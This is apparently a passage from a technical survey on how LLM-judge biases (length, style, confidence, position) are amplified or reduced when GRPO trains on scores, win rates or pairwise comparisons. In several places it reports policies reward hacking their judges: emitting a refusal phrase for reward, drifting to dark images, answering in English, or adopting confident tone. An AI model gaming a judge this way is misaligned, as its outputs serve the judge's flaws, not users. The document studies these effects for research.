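Turning scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench, about an eighth. The other 5.14 came with the new judge, which compares images directly but also reasons before it answers. The ablation therefore can't show how much of the gain is due to comparing.

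Wang and colleagues put more weight on another result of the ablation. They report that win rates from the same scores substantially reduced the dark drift, and conclude that relative comparison is "the key stabilizing factor". Unlike the benchmark results, which are measured, the evidence for reduced drift consists of sample images, with no measure of darkness such as average brightness over many images. The automatic quality scores can't substitute for such a measure, because they did not reflect the problem. The run that drifted towards dark images had a higher aesthetic score than the untrained model, and so did the oversaturated HPSv2 run.

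A further test flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This shows that the training tolerates random noise, but random flips do not imitate a judge that consistently errs in favor of dark images.

### Do win rates avoid the amplification?

Win rates vary more than tightly clustered scores, as Wang and colleagues point out, but their method then divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, which removes the extra spread before the update. With eight images and no ties, the win rates always run from 0/7 to 7/7 and the advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, however much the images differ. Neither scores nor win rates produce smaller updates for groups of nearly identical images.

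A judge that has to rank four equally good answers without ties also produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are noise if the judge orders the answers at random, but if it breaks the ties by length, they are the same biased advantages as in the example with scores of 0.00 to 0.03. Letting the judge declare ties would help, since four tied answers all get an advantage of zero.

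In the earlier four-answer example with a large length bias, replacing scores with ranks would not change the advantages, because the biased scores of 6.5, 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0 are already evenly spaced. The worst answer would still get the highest advantage. In groups of two, scores and ranks always give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference.

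Ranks can amplify small gaps more than scores do. Suppose one answer scores 4 and three others score 8.00, 8.01 and 8.02 because of small differences in length. GRPO gives the three good answers nearly equal advantages, between +0.57 and +0.58, because the poor answer makes the standard deviation large. Ranks give them −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so one good answer gets a negative advantage because it is slightly shorter than the other two.

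Ranks do limit the effect of outliers. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 30, their advantages are −0.66, −0.58, −0.49 and +1.73, so the outlier almost erases the differences between the other three. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that, in general, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ however extreme the reward, but the contrast between the remaining answers shrinks towards zero as the outlier grows. Using ranks restores that contrast and, in this example, lowers the outlier's advantage to +1.34.

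This might explain the sample images in the ablation. If a few very dark images had unusually high scores, win rates would have reduced their advantages and slowed the drift. This mechanism would differ from the illusory advantage, which concerns scores that are too close together. Wang and colleagues do not test the two explanations against each other.

Converting scores to ranks preserves every pair that the judge put in the wrong order. An answer that scores 30 by exploiting the judge still comes first, so the policy still learns to imitate it. Yang and colleagues, who built the translation judge described earlier, stress that GRPO depends on the order within the group and that any reversed pair distorts the update.

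*GOPO* replaces scores with ranks for text too. It sorts a reward model's scores and assigns evenly spaced advantages, from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. The method is meant to amplify small differences, on the grounds that reward models are better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them. That is reasonable if the small differences reflect quality, but the method amplifies differences due to length just as much.

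In *GOPO*'s experiments on summaries and chat, GPT-5 usually preferred the rank-trained policy's answers to those of a GRPO policy trained for the same number of steps, with win rates mostly between 50% and 60%. But the rank-based advantages were also larger, with a standard deviation of about 1.31 instead of 1 for groups of eight, so the policy made larger updates. The rank-trained policies needed about half as many steps to match GRPO's best validation reward. When GPT-5 compared these earlier versions with the final GRPO policies, the earlier versions won only 50% to 53% of the time. Much of the gain may therefore come from faster training, which a higher learning rate might also have given GRPO.

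### Training without the division

A simpler response is to leave the division out, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed with Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They objected that, on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards, division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of this effect. With pass-or-fail rewards, the update is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ when GRPO divides by it and to $\sigma^2$ when Dr. GRPO does not. A group with one correct answer in eight therefore counts 66% as much as an evenly split group with division, and 44% as much without it. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, division raised the share of the total gradient that came from very easy and very hard problems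 from 13.9% to 24.7%.

With a judge's scores, leaving out the division reduces the advantages of the longest and shortest answers in the opening example from ±1.34 to ±0.015. The judge still trades quality for length at the same rate, but the scale of its scores affects training again, so prompts with widely spread scores count for more. If the scores spread widely because of a large bias, as in the last row of the first table, leaving out the division gives that bias more influence.

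An experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk with an extreme reward. Models that answer questions about images received +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. By the end of training, 48% to 53% of GRPO's outputs were classified as reward hacking, depending on model size, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, which does not divide by the group's spread. Yao and colleagues credit GRPO's normalization with diluting the extreme reward, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If one answer in eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO.

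But division can't be the whole explanation. DAPO, a third algorithm in the experiment, also divides by the standard deviation, according to Bay and Yearick, yet the smallest model trained with it hacked at a rate of 67.2%. GRPO also gained reward the most slowly, so it may have hacked less only because its training had not progressed as far.

Ordinary reward models may be a better guide, and the evidence from them favours leaving the division out. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that division helps when scores are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. The paper compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained using a reward model with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions judged by GPT-4o, from 57.01% to 61.18%. The length-corrected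 win rate rose from 48.74% to 52.57%, so longer answers don't explain most of the gain. The experiment did not directly track length or other judge biases, though, so the gain could come from less noise instead of less bias. With pass-or-fail mathematics rewards, the division had little effect.

Other experiments gave mostly similar results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found differences of 0.003 and 0.018 in favour of Dr. GRPO on school mathematics, about as large as the difference between two random seeds. Leaving out the division raised the main score by 0.06 on average in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to express uncertainty accurately.

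*AlphaBet* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's spread can do harm even when the reward has no judge bias. It trained a model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average when a forecaster reports its true probability. With division, the forecasts became overconfident while accuracy stayed about the same, because the division changed which reported probability had the highest average reward.

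### Two other meanings of "bias"

The papers on GRPO also use "bias" for errors that have nothing to do with a judge. One of these errors concerns length and is easy to confuse with a judge's preference for long answers. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and the policy can drift towards long wrong answers even if the grading is perfect. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Wrong answers became much shorter in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but because the method removed both divisions at once, the tests give little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation. They also give no evidence about a judge that prefers long answers, because an automatic check set the rewards.

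Bias can also mean, in the statistical sense, that an estimate is wrong on average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, by Yang and colleagues, describes a skewed group mean that also distorts the advantages. For the earlier prompt, which the policy solves one time in ten, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.90 and a wrong one −0.10 before dividing by the standard deviation. In groups of eight that contain both passes and failures, the averages are about 0.79 and −0.17. Correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and by symmetry wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error, because the standard deviation comes from the same selected groups.

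This error occurs even with perfectly accurate rewards. It arises because some groups drop out of the update, so it should be small with a judge whose fine-grained scores rarely tie. Yang and colleagues extend their proof to continuous rewards for algorithms that skip groups whose rewards are too close together. A developer might add such a rule to stop GRPO from magnifying tiny score differences. This would reduce the amplification of judge bias but introduce some statistical bias.

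## Are judges swayed more by length and style when they compare than when they score?

Judges switch to a more confident or elaborate answer more often when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. In some tests, comparing clearly strengthens this bias. In others, the difference is partly because whole-number scores are too coarse to show a slight preference for style. Such scores also miss slight differences in quality.

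### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran the most direct test. They started with pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions with answers from six chat models, and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer in a different style but keep its facts, figures and mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted this as a flip.

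The rewrites were assertive, prolix or sycophantic. Assertive rewrites sound confident and authoritative. Prolix ones use dense, academic language with advanced vocabulary, so they test more than length. Sycophantic ones are exceptionally polite and supportive, which is milder than agreeing with whatever the user believes.

The judges were two models with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion, from the Llama and Qwen families. When comparing, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the study combined its probabilities for "A", "B" and "tie". When scoring, each judge rated one answer at a time from 1 to 7. The table averages the flip rates over the three styles.

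| Judge | Flips when scoring | Flips when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The style of the rewrite made little difference. Comparisons flipped 35.5% of the time for assertive rewrites, 35.2% for prolix ones and 34.9% for sycophantic ones, while scores flipped 9% to 10% of the time. Larger judges did no better overall than smaller ones. The gap between comparisons and scores was widest for the 70B Llama model, where assertive rewrites flipped 42.5% of comparisons and 7.0% of scores.

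Not every flip is a mistake, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a clearer or more polite answer may really be slightly better. O3-mini also writes much better than some of the models whose answers it rewrote, such as Alpaca-13B. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone. But the judges saw the same rewritten answers in both formats, so improvements from rewriting can't by themselves explain why comparisons flipped nearly four times as often as scores.

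### When style should not count at all

Tripathi and colleagues also built a test, IFEval-TweakSet, in which judges had to assess only whether an answer followed formatting rules, so its style should not have affected their judgments. They adapted the test's 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that a program can check. Each prompt asks a question and sets three rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords.

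When both answers followed all three rules and differed only in style, the correct result was a tie. Judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When comparing the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they were told that they could and that they should ignore length. Assertiveness swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often favoured wordy answers.

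The study then made one answer break one, two or all three rules and gave that answer an assertive tone. Without the tone, the two large judges could identify the rule-following answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several rules. With the tone, their accuracy in comparisons fell sharply when the worse answer broke one or two rules, while their accuracy in scoring hardly changed. This is better evidence that comparing strengthens the bias than the flip rates are, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would have had a low flip rate but failed this test.

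In a last experiment, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo rating, a measure from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses, once from comparisons and once from scores. They then made the answers of the three lowest models in each ranking more assertive. In the comparison-based ranking, these were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and they climbed considerably. The bottom three in the score-based ranking moved less, but they included GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, so that ranking was already partly wrong before the answers were changed.

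### The comparative trap

A year earlier, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had found a similar pattern with trick answers. They used 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a test of judges, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better on the surface but does not follow it. One instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields. The human label favours the vacuum cleaner because the instruction asked for a single example, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list for its breadth when it compared the two.

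Jeong and colleagues also tested judges on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, including those from PRePair, a hybrid method they propose.

| Judge | Trick pairs: scoring | Trick pairs: comparing | Trick pairs: PRePair | Ordinary pairs: scoring | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
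| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

On trick pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did 16 points better when scoring than when comparing, while GPT-4o did only 2 points better. Coarse scores can't explain this gap, because the study calculated each score as an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which makes ties rare.

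On ordinary pairs, all four judges did better when comparing than when scoring. Ties may account for part of that advantage, since the MT-Bench scores were whole numbers and a tie counts as wrong whenever people had a preference. Jeong and colleagues therefore also tested the judges on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, another benchmark for judges, using averaged scores. Comparing still did better, by 4 to 12 points.

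Jeong and colleagues explain the results by comparing them to a job interview. An interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering post might favour Alice because she speaks more fluently, even if Bob has stronger technical skills. Fluency is the easiest difference to notice when the candidates appear side by side. An interviewer who assesses Bob alone has to ask whether he can do the job. But if both candidates speak equally well, seeing them together helps the interviewer notice smaller differences in skill. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by focusing on limited information.

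If this explanation is right, comparing makes the judge give more weight ($\lambda$) to length or style, and subtracting the group average does not correct for that increase.

Jeong and colleagues looked for signs of this mechanism in the judge's explanations. They asked a comparing judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but apparently gave the flaw too little weight. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written explanation need not reflect what determined its verdict.

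PRePair tests the mechanism more directly. The judge analysed each answer in a separate call, then compared the two with both analyses in the prompt. In a control version, the judge wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view. On trick pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 54.2% accuracy with separate analyses and 37.6% with joint ones, so most of the gain came from analysing the answers separately. GPT-4o reached 86.2% with either version.

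The method requires extra calls, but the analyses can be reused, so a group of eight answers needs only eight analyses for all 28 comparisons. On ordinary pairs, PRePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points compared with plain comparison and barely changed the accuracy of the other two judges.

### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

Later studies mostly confirm that comparing works better than scoring when no one has planted anything to mislead the judge. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), comparisons matched the majority of human raters 73% of the time, while separate scores did so 63% to 69% of the time.

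*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash predict human ratings from a screenshot and a personal profile. Comparing put pairs in the right order more often than scoring in 11 of 12 tests, by up to 4.2 percentage points. It also helped with pairs only one rating point apart, by up to 3.8 percentage points. However, this task differs from judging a model's answers.

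Judges also agree more with one another when they compare. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single judge could rank AI systems if it had unlimited test questions. This limit is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between the systems' results and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that arises because different judges favour different systems. More questions can't reduce $\sigma_{sj}^2$, but more judges can. For scores from 0 to 5, the limit ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 with a panel of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With six current judges it ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. For comparisons with a fixed baseline model it was 0.986, although this estimate rests on only 11 systems and four judges.

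High agreement between judges does not rule out a shared bias. If every judge prefers confident answers, a system that writes confidently will do well with all of them. This raises $\sigma_s^2$ and makes the judging look more reliable.

In the advice study, two judges assessed six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. The correlation between the two judges' advantages within each situation, which GRPO trains on, was 0.71 for comparisons and 0.36 for separate scores. Training on comparisons would therefore depend less on the choice of judge, but here too the judges may agree partly because they like the same style.

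### Are the ties right?

Much of the advantage of comparing answers over scoring them comes from breaking ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The table shows the results for 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 both scored and compared.

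| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference labels when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery measures how much the judge's choices improve on random ones, on a scale where choosing at random is 0% and always choosing the answer with the better reference label is 100%.

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When it compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. So it could detect many differences that its scores did not show.

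Comparisons lost their advantage in a stricter test, where the judge had to find the best of four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% when it compared all six pairs and 26.2% when it scored the answers. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores. The samples are small, but choosing among four answers is closer to ranking a GRPO group than judging a single pair is.

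Some ties are correct, as they were in IFEval-TweakSet. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed a small public sample in which GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers a score of 0.85 out of 1. Its scores for two answers to the same prompt tied in 12 of 14 pairs when the answers came from copies of the same model, but in only 2 of 20 when one model was deliberately unhelpful.

Answers in a GRPO group also come from one model, so their scores should often tie. Landesberg ran a pilot test with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt, all from a single model. GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied in 69.4% of pairs. Recovery was 2.2%, so choosing by score was hardly better than choosing at random.

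Scoring has its own bias, which can also produce ties. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that judges prefer score options at certain positions in a rubric's list. A judge that prefers one option will give the same score to answers that deserve different ones.

Comparing has the opposite weakness, since a judge may pick a winner even when the answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet for half of the pairs, no more than about 4% to 6% of the comparisons disagreed with the majority verdict. The average over all pairs was 13.6%, because the judgments on some pairs were split almost evenly.

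Yagubyan treats this as a sign that comparisons exaggerate differences. But both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scores had little room to differ. A consistent verdict could reflect a small difference in quality or a fixed preference for one style, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Noisy scores can also hide a bias. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which tests judges of recorded speech, changes in loudness had no significant effect on a Gemini judge's scores. When the same judge compared recordings, it preferred louder versions and rejected quieter ones. The study concludes that noise in the scores had hidden this preference, although comparing might instead have created it. Verdicts on individual items were only weakly related between the two formats, so comparing does more than measure the same opinion more precisely.

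### Newer judges and judges that reason

The largest gaps between scoring and comparing come from older judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested in comparisons on MT-Bench, about a tenth of the effects reported in studies from 2023. The paper lists as limitations that it used only one judging prompt and one measure of length.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger differences between judges. When one answer in a pair contained extra text, three judges, including a Llama model, preferred it, with bias values between 0.24 and 0.44. A Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). If length barely affects a judge's choices, there is little length bias for comparison to amplify, though the judge may still prefer a confident tone.

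Reasoning before the verdict can also reduce bias in comparisons. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without its reasoning mode. When another model made the worse answer in each pair longer, the judge's verdict stayed the same in an average of 83.5% of cases with reasoning and 73.9% without it.

Prompting a judge to reason has had mixed results. Jeong and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before a comparison lowered accuracy on trick pairs from 36.1% to 31.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 85.9% to 83.1% for GPT-4o. But *Judging the Judges* found that step-by-step reasoning was the best single strategy on LLMBar for its Claude, GPT-4o and Llama judges.

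Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of both formats with reasoning judges in *J1*. They trained judges to reason before scoring or comparing, using the same 22,000 pairs of answers for both formats. They then tested the judges on answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, science and coding.

The scoring and comparing judges were almost equally accurate. The 70B scoring judge gave the correct answer a higher score in 65.0% of pairs and tied in 13.7%. The 70B comparing judge chose correctly in both orders in 61.2% of pairs and changed its verdict when the order was swapped in 21.9%. If a tie or a changed verdict counts as half right, the scoring judge is 71.9% accurate and the comparing judge 72.2%. For the 8B judges, the same calculation gives 58.5% for scoring and 58.3% for the most consistent comparing judge.

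This fits the narrow gap for GPT-4o on trick pairs. But Whitehouse and colleagues did not add misleading style to the answers, and Jayarao and colleagues tested only comparisons. Their results suggest that better reasoning narrows the gap in style bias between comparing and scoring, but neither study measured it.

### What a low flip rate means for training

Tripathi and colleagues warn that comparisons can produce misleading training signals, but they tested judges and did not train a policy. A coarse score flips less often partly because it distinguishes less finely between responses, so their flip rates do not translate directly into effects on training.

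Suppose a judge would place two answers at 5.6 and 5.4 but reports only whole marks, so they get 6 and 5. Rewriting the worse answer in a confident tone then raises it by half a mark, to 5.9. The judge now prefers the rewrite when it compares the two answers, but when it scores them, both get 6, and a tie does not count as a flip.

A bonus of less than one mark can never flip a pair of whole-number scores. The worse answer starts at least one mark behind, so it would have to gain at least two to get ahead, and a bonus this small can raise a rounded score by at most one. The same judge with the same bias could therefore flip comparisons often without ever flipping a pair of scores.

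The high tie rates suggest that the scores in the study were coarse in this way. Tripathi and colleagues describe each score as an average of the seven possible marks, weighted by the judge's probability for each. Two such averages would almost never be identical, so the ties are probably between rounded scores. If the scores on MT-Bench were not rounded, the low flip rate there would be stronger evidence that scoring resists style. Coarseness also can't explain why scoring was more accurate with rule-breaking answers.

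Small gaps matter in training because GRPO scales them up. The table uses an example group of eight equally good answers, two of which have a confident tone that the judge slightly prefers. The win rates assume that a confident answer always beats a plain one and that answers with the same tone tie.

| What the judge reports | Confident answers | Plain answers | Advantage of confident answers | Advantage of plain answers |
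|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number scores | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrounded scores | 6.02 | 6.01 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Win rates | 6.5/7 | 2.5/7 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With whole-number scores, the policy learns nothing from this group, so it doesn't learn the tone. Unrounded scores from the same judge offer no protection, because they produce the same update as comparisons. Averaging over the judge's probabilities makes scores more precise, so it would remove the robustness that comes from ties.

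Rounding doesn't block the bias completely either. Suppose the confident tone adds 0.2 marks, and the unrounded scores for different prompts are spread evenly between whole marks. On one prompt in five, the bonus then lifts the confident answers over a rounding threshold, so they score 7 instead of 6 and get the full advantage of +1.73. Over many prompts, GRPO therefore pushes the policy towards confidence a fifth as strongly, on average, as it would with comparisons. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, rounding would not weaken the average push at all, because a one-mark gap on a fifth of the prompts averages out to the original 0.2.

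A real quality difference of 0.2 marks would also show up on only one prompt in five. Rounding weakens small signals from style and quality alike, so it helps when the answers in a group differ a lot in quality and the judge's preference for style is slight. It does more harm when the answers are close in quality, because the policy loses most of what it could learn from them.

In Landesberg's experiment, comparing identified the better answer in 78.5% of the pairs that GPT-5 scored equally, which gives an idea of this loss. Whether the extra information would improve a policy depends on if the remaining errors are random or consistently favour something like a confident tone. Landesberg did not separate the errors by cause or train a policy.

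Tripathi and colleagues also tested only three styles, and a policy in training may find another feature that raises even whole-number scores. For example, the translation policy that learned to answer in English was trained with a judge that scored one translation at a time.

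## Does position bias cancel when the order is shuffled or swapped?

Judging each pair in both orders, or in a random order, removes the advantage of either position on average. But it makes the verdicts depend less on real differences in quality, and it doesn't correct a preference for length or style.

### What averaging two orders does

Suppose a judge picks the first of two answers with probability

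$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the judge finds the first answer than the second, $\beta$ is how much the judge favours an answer for being first, and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as before. A negative $\beta$ means the judge favours an answer for being second. Models of paired comparisons with such an order term go back to 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026).

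The table shows how often the better answer wins if it is better by 1.

| | No position bias | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer shown first | 73% | 95% |
| Better answer shown second | 73% | 27% |
| Average of both orders | 73% | 61% |

If the two answers were equally good, the biased judge would pick the first one 88% of the time, but each answer would win half the time over both orders. Using both orders therefore removes the favouritism, but the better answer's win rate still falls from 73% to 61%.

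*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this loss. For answers close in quality, the log-odds of the averaged verdict respond to a quality difference only $1 - D^2$ times as strongly as they would without position bias, where $D = \tanh(\beta/2)$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is 0.42. Most real judges lose much less. Across 15 judges, the median sensitivity to quality after averaging both orders was 93% of the judge's sensitivity in a model that included position, though for Llama-4-Scout it was only 54%. These figures exclude three judges for which the ratio was zero or undefined, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer more than 99% of the time.

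The loss comes from averaging probabilities. If the judge reports its probabilities, a developer can average the log-odds instead. In the example, the log-odds are 3 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Their average is 1, which corresponds to the original 73%. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that preference can be separated from position by judging the answers in both orders, but not in only one.

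### Length bias survives the swap

A judge that likes long answers has this preference inside $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = (q_1 - q_2) + \lambda (f_1 - f_2)$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the whole expression, so length still trades off against quality at the same rate $\lambda$. In the earlier four-answer example, length gives the worst answer a lead of 0.5 over the best one. The worst answer therefore wins 62% of their comparisons without position bias, and 55% with $\beta = 2$ after averaging both orders. Averaging moves the win rate closer to 50% but can never change which answer is favored.

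*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen judges on sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements. Some answers also contained elaboration that sounded authoritative but added nothing. The judges compared every pair in both orders to find the five answers with only true statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly favoured the answer shown first ($\beta$ = 1.42), yet counting its wins identified all five. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the first answer only weakly (0.35) but strongly preferred elaboration, and counting its wins identified only half. Adjusting for elaboration raised this to 82%, so poor judging ability can't explain most of the loss.

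The adjustment worked because the experiment made elaboration unrelated to quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons alone can show whether an elaborate answer wins because it is better or because the judge favors elaboration. Comparisons can reveal the position effect, because the same two answers appear in both orders.

### Why a policy can't learn to exploit a random position

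The policy can change the length of its answers but not their position in the judge's prompt. If the order is random, an answer's position bonus is independent of its text, so like a baseline it adds nothing to the average update. In the logistic model, the bonus is not simply added to the reward, but the win rate averaged over both orders still depends only on $\Delta$.

Position bias still adds noise when the order is shuffled. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and the policy has written eight equally good ones. If each pair appears once in random order, some answers appear first more often than others, and GRPO turns these chance differences into advantages as large as real differences in quality would produce. If each pair appears in both orders, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons and all the advantages are zero.

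Swapping also takes fewer calls than shuffling when the bias is weaker. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, a judge that sees the answers in a random order on each call needs about 5.3 times as many calls as an unbiased judge to tell which of two answers is better. If half the calls use each order, it needs only about 2.7 times as many. Both figures assume that the judge's verdicts vary independently from call to call.

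The protection fails if the order depends on the content of the answers. Suppose a training system lists answers as they finish generating, so that the judge reads the shorter answer first in 80% of pairs. With $\beta = 2$, the shorter of two equally good answers then wins 73% of the time, even though the judge has no length bias. The policy can learn to win more often by writing less. Sorting answers by an earlier score can have the same effect. So can a seeded tournament bracket, like the one in the training method ArenaRL, if the seeding also decides which answer the judge reads first. Putting every answer first the same number of times overall is not enough, as Liu and colleagues point out for their model, because the order has to be balanced within each comparison.

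A fixed order is less of a problem in GRPO because the policy samples all the answers in a group in the same way, so the third answer is no more likely to be long than the seventh. It can matter more elsewhere. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system whose judge reads all candidate solutions in the same order in each of its three runs. Some candidates are code and others are prose. If the list put one kind first, position bias would favour that kind in every run, so repeating the run wouldn't help.

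Position bias also doesn't cancel when being first helps some answers more than others. Suppose it adds 3 to a confident answer's score but only 1 to a plain one's. If both are equally good, the confident answer wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. These are the same numbers as in the first table, where one answer was actually better by 1. Swapping can't remove this bias, and a policy could learn to exploit it.

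### How strong is position bias in recent judges?

Position bias is often weak in recent general-purpose models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt twice. The excess was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two older OpenAI judges, and at most 6 per 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

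The same study found more position bias in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight were biased, and the worst changed 24 verdicts per 100. These models are attractive for training, which needs a huge number of comparisons, because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much per verdict as the 2026 language-model judges.

A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't guarantee a small $\beta$, since a pull towards one position rarely changes the verdict when one answer is clearly better. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is most pronounced when the answers are close in quality, as they often are in a GRPO group. The estimates of $\beta$ by Xu, Zeng and colleagues may therefore be a better guide for training than the rate of changed verdicts. They range from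 −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and almost zero for DeepSeek-V4-pro. At +0.95, the judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 72% of the time.

The direction of position bias can vary even for the same model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in that study, with an estimate of −0.84. In Yagubyan's test, it gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Some of those first answers may have been better, but the contrast suggests that a correction estimated on one task may not work on another.

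There is less evidence on longer lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had judges rank five answers at a time. Across 15,000 rankings, an answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the list, compared with 20% if position had no effect. This bias is mild, but the result covers only lists of five.

### Scoring with a rubric has a position bias too

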